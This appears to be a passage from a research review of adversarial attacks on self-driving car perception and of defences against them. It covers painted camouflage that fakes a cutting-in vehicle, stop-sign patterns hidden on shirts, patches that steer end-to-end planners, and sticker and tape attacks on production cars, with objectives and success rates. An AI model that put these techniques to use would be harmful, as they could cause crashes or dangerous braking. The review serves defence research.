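Each figure comes from ten runs, and the 10% result required an extra smoothness term. The average is about 70%, compared with 20% when the researchers changed only the distribution of sizes and 28% when they changed only the range of distances. Faster cars were easier to fool because they must start braking farther from the sign, where it looks smaller and the attack is stronger.

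So the original attacks failed partly because of a design fault that an attacker could correct, at least with full access to the detector. They also didn't fail for every kind of object. When the researchers used a published T-shirt pattern to hide a pedestrian, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and in 82% with their redesigned version. The original pattern hid the pedestrian from YOLOv2 in 86% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

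### False movements that build up over time

A car can also brake for something that isn't happening. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a fixed paint pattern that makes a vehicle in another lane, or a parked one, appear to cut in front of the car. Most camouflage has to work in the same way from every angle. This pattern instead exploits the changing angle as one vehicle passes another, so that the detector places the vehicle a little farther to the side in each frame. The researchers chose the pattern $\delta$ to solve

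$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{3} d_k \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{2} \big(d_{k+1}-d_k-\bar s\big)^2$$

Here $d_k$ is the sideways error in frame $k$ and $\bar s$ is the desired increase in that error from one frame to the next. The first sum rewards a large error and the second keeps its growth steady, because a tracker may reject a sudden jump. If the frames are half a second apart, an error that grows by 0.2 metres per frame looks like a vehicle drifting sideways at 0.4 metres per second. The prediction module extends that drift into the car's path, and the planner brakes.

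The researchers added the paint digitally to scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. In scenes they had not used to design the pattern, the error grew from 0.12 to 0.52 metres over three frames on average. The planner braked hard in 55% of these tests with one version of the later software and in 62% with another. The highest reported rate, 87.5%, is seven out of eight scenes with vans, which the researchers used both to design the pattern and to test it.

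Some of the braking may have had little to do with the false drift. When the researchers removed the term that pushes the vehicle sideways, the final error fell to 0.12 metres, but the planner still braked hard in 16% and 23% of tests. The pattern also barely transferred to a detector other than the one used to design it, where the final error was at most 0.13 metres. The scenes were recordings, so the view could not change when the planner braked. Ju and colleagues call the camouflage natural, but they only made it smooth and printable, and they report no human ratings.

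*Dynamic Deception* tested a false stop sign in CARLA, where the simulated car could respond to it. The researchers hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, put the picture on pedestrians' T-shirts and removed the real stop sign from a junction. A single pedestrian, standing or walking, never made the car stop in ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the flower didn't make it stop either when they stood still. When they walked alongside the car, the flower stayed in view for longer and the car stopped in five of ten runs. Repeated detections of a stop sign had already slowed the car before it reached the junction.

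| Shirts on the two walking pedestrians | Full stops in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Flower with the hidden pattern | 5 |
| Plain flower | 3 |
| Ordinary shirts | 1 |

With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be chance. Even a difference between five and one would arise by chance about one time in seven. The detector used to design the hidden pattern detected a stop sign in 32.6% of test images with the pattern, compared with 0.7% with the plain flower. But the driving model in the simulated car detected stop signs about equally often with both. For that model, the flower's resemblance to a stop sign may explain most of the effect, so an attacker might not need to optimise a pattern.

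The choice of model and junction also limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers used the only one of the 27 available driving models that stopped properly for real stop signs. At this junction, it detected about six stop signs per run even without pedestrians, so making it stop may have been easy.

### Planners that choose from a list of paths

Some end-to-end planners start with a fixed list of possible paths, score each one using the camera images and follow the path with the highest score. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four of these. If $\ell_v(I)$ is the score of path $v$ for the images $I$, the planner follows

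$$v^{*} = \arg\max_v\, \ell_v(I)$$

A small change in scores can reverse a close decision. If a safe path scores 5.0 and a dangerous one 4.9, lowering the first by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 gives the dangerous path the higher score. Because the choice jumps from one path to another, it gives the attacker no useful gradient. While designing the attack, the researchers therefore replaced the choice with an average of all the paths, weighted by score, and pushed this average towards fast driving, sideways drift and sudden braking.

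Adding noise of up to 8 levels to the front camera's images raised the share of scenes in which the planned path caused a collision from 1–11% to 26–51%. This attack requires access to the camera feed. The researchers also tested a patch half as tall and half as wide as the vehicle ahead, pasted digitally onto the image of that vehicle at a distance of 5 to 10 metres.

On one recorded drive, or log, the patch had a 100% success rate against all four planners, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. An attack counted as successful if it lowered an overall driving score by any amount. The rates across all logs are multiples of 1/67, which suggests that each log counted as a single success or failure, in which case the rate for one log could only be 0% or 100%. A patch of random colours also scored 100% against two of the planners on this log.

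| Planner | Success over all logs: random patch | Success over all logs: optimised patch | Collisions: no patch | Collisions: random patch | Collisions: optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45% | 69% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 55% | 61% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 48% | 51% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 42% | 52% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The optimised patch made collisions about ten times as common for DiffusionDrive but hardly changed the collision rate for GTRS-DP. None of the planners had a final check to reject a path that would hit something, and Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding one. Such a check might reject many of these paths, provided that it did not rely on the same image features that the patch had distorted. The patch began as random colours, and the researchers did not try to make it look ordinary.

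### Early demonstrations on production cars

In the shadow attack, an add-on device called the Comma 3X steered the real car. Researchers have also tested the driving systems that manufacturers install.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that stickers on the road could lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane. An extract posted to the Nexa mailing list under the same title describes three "inconspicuous" tiny squares that the software detected as a lane when the team added them to a camera image. Their small size doesn't show how drivers would react to them.

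The team knew far more about the car than a roadside attacker normally would. It had full control of the Autopilot computer, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said the attack raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Tesla replied that it was "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so, the South China Morning Post reported. Tesla's argument depends on drivers having enough time to take over, which the dirty-road study gives reason to doubt.

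Later that year, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that the false lane had not yet been shown in real driving conditions. Working at Harman, a car-electronics company, they tested a production car's sign reader on a track in the Negev desert. They altered speed signs only in shades of grey, which they thought people might take for wear or sun damage, but they did not test this on people.

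The researchers had no access to the car's software, so they first screened about 1,500 designs by showing them on a television to a different classifier. About 100 passed, and they chose a smaller set to print. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening. Cases where the sign reader froze for about a minute counted as successes, but cases where it ignored the sign did not.

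In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used a short piece of black tape to lengthen a stroke of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85. A person could still read the sign correctly and might have taken the tape for petty vandalism.

### Cars that remember signs

These demonstrations each involved one make of car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars' sign-recognition systems. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

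The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, with three runs each. Two combinations succeeded in every run and the other 28 failed in every run, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. One of the attacks had fooled an unnamed production car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in these tests. The overall pattern is much clearer than the result for any single combination, since three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%.

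Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One came from an attack with a published transfer rate of only 18.9% between research models, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that a particular product is safe. The researchers reported the problem to the manufacturer.

To find out why most attacks failed, researchers showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker typically keeps an object for at most three seconds, but these cars stored the sign and its position until they had passed that position.

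This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car has $m$ chances to read a sign on the way towards it, and the attack succeeds on chance $j$ with probability $f_j$. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j), \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

where $d$ is the distance from which the car can read the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a reading. An attack that hides a sign must work every time, while a false sign has to work only once. With five chances and a 50% success rate on each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

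Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to outdoor measurements of printed stop signs. The table shows the results for attackers with full access to the detector.

| Hiding attack | Average success over distances | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (from Eykholt's group) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The estimate fell from 39.1% to 12.6% on average when the three attacks were transferred to other detectors. The estimates with memory were much higher for false stop signs made with SIB, at 87.6% with full access and 64.2% after transfer. These higher estimates fit DiffSign's success with false signs on two production vehicles.

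However, memory does not explain all of the failures. All six attacks failed on one of the four cars even though it did not store stop signs in the experiment, and the car that the attacks did fool had stored them. Poor transfer to unfamiliar software is probably also a large part of the explanation. The researchers describe memory only as one potential major factor.

The low test speed may also have protected the cars. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour, the limit on the rooftop car park they used. If a car can read a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 18 chances to do so at 5 miles per hour but only three at 30. An attack that blocks 90% of those chances would hide the sign for the whole approach 15% of the time at 5 miles per hour and 73% of the time at 30. The 6.7% could therefore be too low for normal traffic.

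The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the cars sold in the United States in 2023 that can read traffic signs. That figure counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. They judged success by the sign displayed on the dashboard, which doesn't show whether a car would have braked or changed speed.

### What an absence of reported attacks would mean

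Researchers staged all these tests, so the results don't measure how often anyone attempts such an attack maliciously. Records of real incidents may also miss these attacks, because they are designed to be overlooked. To confirm one, an investigator has to connect a driving error with an object beside the road, obtain the object or a good recording of it, show that it caused the error, and establish that someone intended this.

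An attack can be hard to recognize and to prove. If a car does not display a speed limit, its driver will probably assume that the camera missed the sign. Robotaxis already break traffic rules without any attacker, so a few extra errors would be hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Intent may be the hardest part to prove. In the CARLA test, ordinary floral shirts stopped the car in three of ten runs, and an investigator could not tell from such a shirt whether its wearer meant to stop the car.

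Suppose that $n$ attacks have caused driving errors, and that someone recognises and reports each one with probability $q$. The chance that no report exists is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If people recognised half of all attacks, five attacks would leave no report only 3% of the time. If they recognised one in a hundred, 300 attacks would leave no report about 5% of the time. A lack of reports would therefore be good evidence against frequent conspicuous attacks, but much weaker evidence against inconspicuous ones.

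An empty record would be stronger evidence about serious harm than about attempts. A fatal crash brings investigators, vehicle data and video, all of which raise $q$, whereas a needless stop at an empty junction may not lead to a complaint. An empty record could also mean that people had tried and failed. In the production-car study, 28 of 30 combinations left the sign reader working normally, and a failed attack of that kind leaves behind only a sign with stickers on it.

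## Tests of defences against attacks that look ordinary

Cars may resist some attacks by accident, for example because their software keeps detected signs in memory. Many of the defences that researchers have built deliberately detect patches by the strong, busy texture that makes them conspicuous to people. A defence that stops garish patches may therefore do much worse against a pattern that passes for wear or advertising. How much a disguise helps the attacker depends on the signal the defence uses.

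| Signal | What the defence does | Does the attack have to look strange? |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual texture | Finds suspicious areas and covers or blurs them | Usually, at least to the software |
| Image clean-up | Compresses, smooths or adds noise to every image | No, but it has to rely on fine detail |
| Agreement across frames or cameras | Looks for conflicts between successive or overlapping images | No, but its effect has to be inconsistent |
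| Agreement across sensors or maps | Compares the camera's result with lidar, radar or a stored map | No, but the other source has to be right |
| Training on attacked examples | Teaches the model itself to resist | No, but the training has to carry over to new attacks |

### Detectors that look for patches

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, built an early detector aimed at natural-looking patches. They collected 9,266 images containing 25 different patches, 15 of them natural-looking, and retrained YOLOv5 to find only one kind of object, a patch. The training minimised

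$$(1-\alpha)\,L_d(x) + \alpha\,L_d(G(x)) + \beta\,\|F(x)-F(G(x))\|^2$$

Here $G(x)$ is a sharpened copy of the image $x$, $L_d$ is the usual detection loss and $F$ gives the features the network extracts. Sharpening makes the fine detail of a patch and its surroundings more alike, so the detector has to learn to find patches that don't stand out by their fine detail.

NAPGuard's average AP50 for finding natural-looking patches was 91.0, compared with 30.8 for Ad-YOLO, an earlier patch detector. The researchers emphasise this 60.24-point gain, but Ad-YOLO was also trained to detect ordinary objects. A plain YOLOv5 trained to find only patches scored 52.9, so the new method added about 38 points. The images were photographs of people and everyday scenes, and the scores don't measure how often NAPGuard would flag a harmless poster.

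Finding a patch also doesn't guarantee that the detector will find the object behind it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 patches. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. NutNet flags areas that differ from what a network has learned from clean images. A third defence, SAC, outlines suspicious areas and masks them. For four of the patches, the table shows how well detectors found people carrying them.

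| Patch | Appearance | AP50: no defence | AP50: SAC | AP50: NAPGuard | AP50: NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Conspicuous | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| AdvPatch | Conspicuous | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| GNAP | Natural-looking | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP | Natural-looking | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

NAPGuard raised the detectors' scores by more than 40 points against the conspicuous patches but only 3 to 8 against the natural-looking ones, partly because the natural-looking patches did less harm to begin with. If the detectors would have scored 90 without any patch, NAPGuard recovered 72% to 80% of the loss from the conspicuous patches and 15% to 47% of the loss from the natural-looking ones. The disguise weakened the defence, but with NAPGuard running, the detectors scored similarly against both kinds of patch.

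Wu and colleagues attributed the difficulty of detecting natural-looking patches to differences in fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and conspicuous patches. They argue that natural-looking patches vary more, so a detector trained on a few of them has had few examples that resemble a new one. When they retrained NAPGuard on their larger collection, its score against DM-NAP rose from 71.4 to 85.7. Its average score against two patches missing from the collection rose from about 51 to 72, but both were conspicuous.

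*IAP* shows that a defence can depend on patches being conspicuous. SAC cut the success rates of two conspicuous patches to under 4%, but a patch that people rarely noticed succeeded every time against it. The same patch succeeded 79% to nearly 100% of the time against five other defences. These were digital tests on a classifier, with a new patch for every photograph, so the rates don't carry over to a sticker on a road.

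However, a patch detector won't necessarily catch an attack that people rate as unnatural. Participants in the IAP study nearly always spotted the rival patch, but it still succeeded in 68% to 96% of cases against five of the six defences.

False signs are even harder for these defences, because the whole picture resembles something the car needs to read. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that DiffSign's false signs succeeded in 83% of cases against NAPGuard, 58% against SAC and 44% against NutNet. However, NutNet also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%, compared with 97% with NAPGuard.

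The researchers also tried ContraNet, which checks whether an image's meaning fits the label the model gives it. It caught the false signs without lettering but missed those with lettering, even some that people might not be able to read. The researchers suggest training sign-recognition models to rely more on lettering, so that they recognise signs more as people do.

### Cleaning up the image

Image clean-up treats every frame the same way, without searching for anything suspicious. The DiffSign team tried compressing images, adding noise, smoothing them in two ways and reducing the number of brightness levels. At high strength, every method except the last stopped some attacks, but not all.

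Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested a compression-based defence against AdvPatch, one of the conspicuous patches in the table above. The detector's AP50 was 52.6 with compression and 55.5 without it. They explain that such patches consist of fairly large blocks of colour, which clean-up designed for faint noise is unlikely to remove. Broad strips of sunlight also survived most clean-up in the tests on lane detectors. Bold patches and soft shadows can both survive, so how strange an attack looks makes little difference to whether clean-up removes it.

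### Agreement across frames and cameras

Defences can sometimes detect an attack because it works in one frame and fails in the next. *AdvSerial* reports that a 3D detector that combines successive frames filtered out patterns with an inconsistent effect, but not a pattern designed to have a steady effect. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes a test in which infrared light on a sign produced the attacker's chosen label in 162 of 163 video frames. People can't see this light, and a check for sudden changes in the label would have found almost nothing.

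In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. They first attacked two end-to-end driving models in CARLA, where each driving error changed what the cameras saw next. They simulated blur caused by sound, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and faint digital noise that creates false objects.

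Continuous blur lowered one model's driving score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring only about two frames a second lowered it to 36. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Some weaker attacks did more harm than stronger ones, so the results from this single route are probably noisy.

The researchers then tested the detector on recorded frames, so the test didn't measure whether an alarm would have prevented a crash. The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the attacks were the same three types used in training. With only 1,780 clean samples, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/1780 \approx 0.17\%$. For a detector that checks 20 frames a second, that would mean about 120 false alarms an hour.

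Sahu and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background interference would disrupt. That argument doesn't apply to a printed pattern, which an attacker can refine on a computer beforehand. They didn't test patches or camouflage. A painted car gives the detector less evidence because neighbouring cameras all record the same paint.

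### Checks against other sensors or a map

Lidar would measure AdvRoad's poster as flat ground, however convincing its texture. A stored speed limit of 50 km/h would contradict a false 5 km/h sign, even if people took the sign for street art. Neither check depends on how the attack looks, so disguising it doesn't help against them.

Deciding which source to rely on is difficult. A car that always relied on its map would ignore a temporary speed limit at roadworks. An attack may also fool both sources at once, as Cao and colleagues' traffic cone did.

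### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training changes the model instead of adding a filter. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has an inner step, which searches for a harmful change as an attacker would, and an outer step, which trains the model to withstand it. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector against small patches on objects combined with faint noise over the whole image. They then tested it on clothing covered in adversarial patterns, which it had not seen in training.

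The table combines their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers. The defences in the last two rows protect a detector that had already been trained on faint noise. AdvTexture clothing can use any colours, while AdvCaT clothing imitates ordinary camouflage. The attackers knew each defence and designed their patterns to defeat it.

| Defence | AP50: AdvPatch | AP50: AdvTexture | AP50: AdvCaT |
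|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Noise training | 55.5 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Noise training and NAPGuard | 82.1 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| Noise training and ASD | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Li and colleagues tested ten defences that involved no adversarial training, including NAPGuard, and none scored above 6 against either kind of clothing. PBCAT did almost equally well against both, which suggests that it works even when the attack doesn't look strange. The pattern was less clear on other detectors. One scored 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT, while another scored 16.8 and 56.8. On the main detector, PBCAT lowered the score on unaltered photographs slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4.

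The clothing tests show that an attack's size matters as well as its appearance. Adding NAPGuard to noise training raised the score against AdvPatch by 27 points but barely changed it against AdvCaT. It slightly lowered the score against AdvTexture, which is conspicuous but covers the whole garment.

ASD, Zhang and colleagues' defence, compares the brightness of neighbouring areas at several scales and blurs areas of unusually strong contrast. It added 41 points against AdvTexture but only 15 against AdvCaT, whose limited colours keep its contrast low. When ASD protected an ordinary detector, attackers who kept AdvPatch's contrast below ASD's threshold lowered the score to 58.8. When the detector was also trained with noise, the most successful of three attacks designed to defeat ASD lowered the score only to 88.0, because the training protects against the weaker patterns that ASD lets through.

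Lyu and colleagues retrained bird's-eye-view models on 500 simulated samples of their own vehicle camouflage. Retraining raised the detection score of the model they had designed the camouflage to fool from 19.1 to 61.5, almost its score with a plain car. A related model improved only from 28.5 to 47.9, compared with 72.1 for a plain car. The tests used the same camouflage as the training, so the results don't show how well retraining works against a new design.

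### What a fair test would contain

A fair test would include conspicuous patches, natural-looking designs, and attacks that use shadows, projections or infrared light. The conspicuous and disguised attacks should do similar damage to an undefended model. Otherwise, a small improvement from a defence may only mean that the attack was weak, which was partly the case in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Some designs should be left out of the training data, and some attackers should know the defence, since Zheng and colleagues found that such attackers could bypass many of the defences they tested.

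A defence for driving must also be fast. PAD, which resisted informed attackers, took about 30 seconds per image, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 400 metres in that time. In physical tests, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image.

The test also needs harmless oddities, such as faded signs, graffiti, advertising wraps, murals and ordinary shadows. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests patch detectors in a similar way, by adding ordinary image noise to the test pictures but not the training pictures.

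*FlyTrap* (2025), a study of drones that follow people, shows why it is useful to test defences on harmless objects as well as attacks. The researchers designed an umbrella to mislead the drone without triggering defences that check for consistency. It set off fewer alarms than an ordinary umbrella in almost every comparison. A defence strict enough to catch the attack would therefore also flag ordinary umbrellas.

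On the road, harmless oddities vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose that one odd-looking object in 100,000 is an attack, and that a defence catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless oddities. The chance that an alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100. If the car braked at every alarm, the defence itself would cause the needless stops that some attackers want. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent harmless examples without a single alarm. They would also have to run the defence in a moving car or a simulator that responds to it, because a recorded image can't show whether the car slows down, stops or hands control to the driver.
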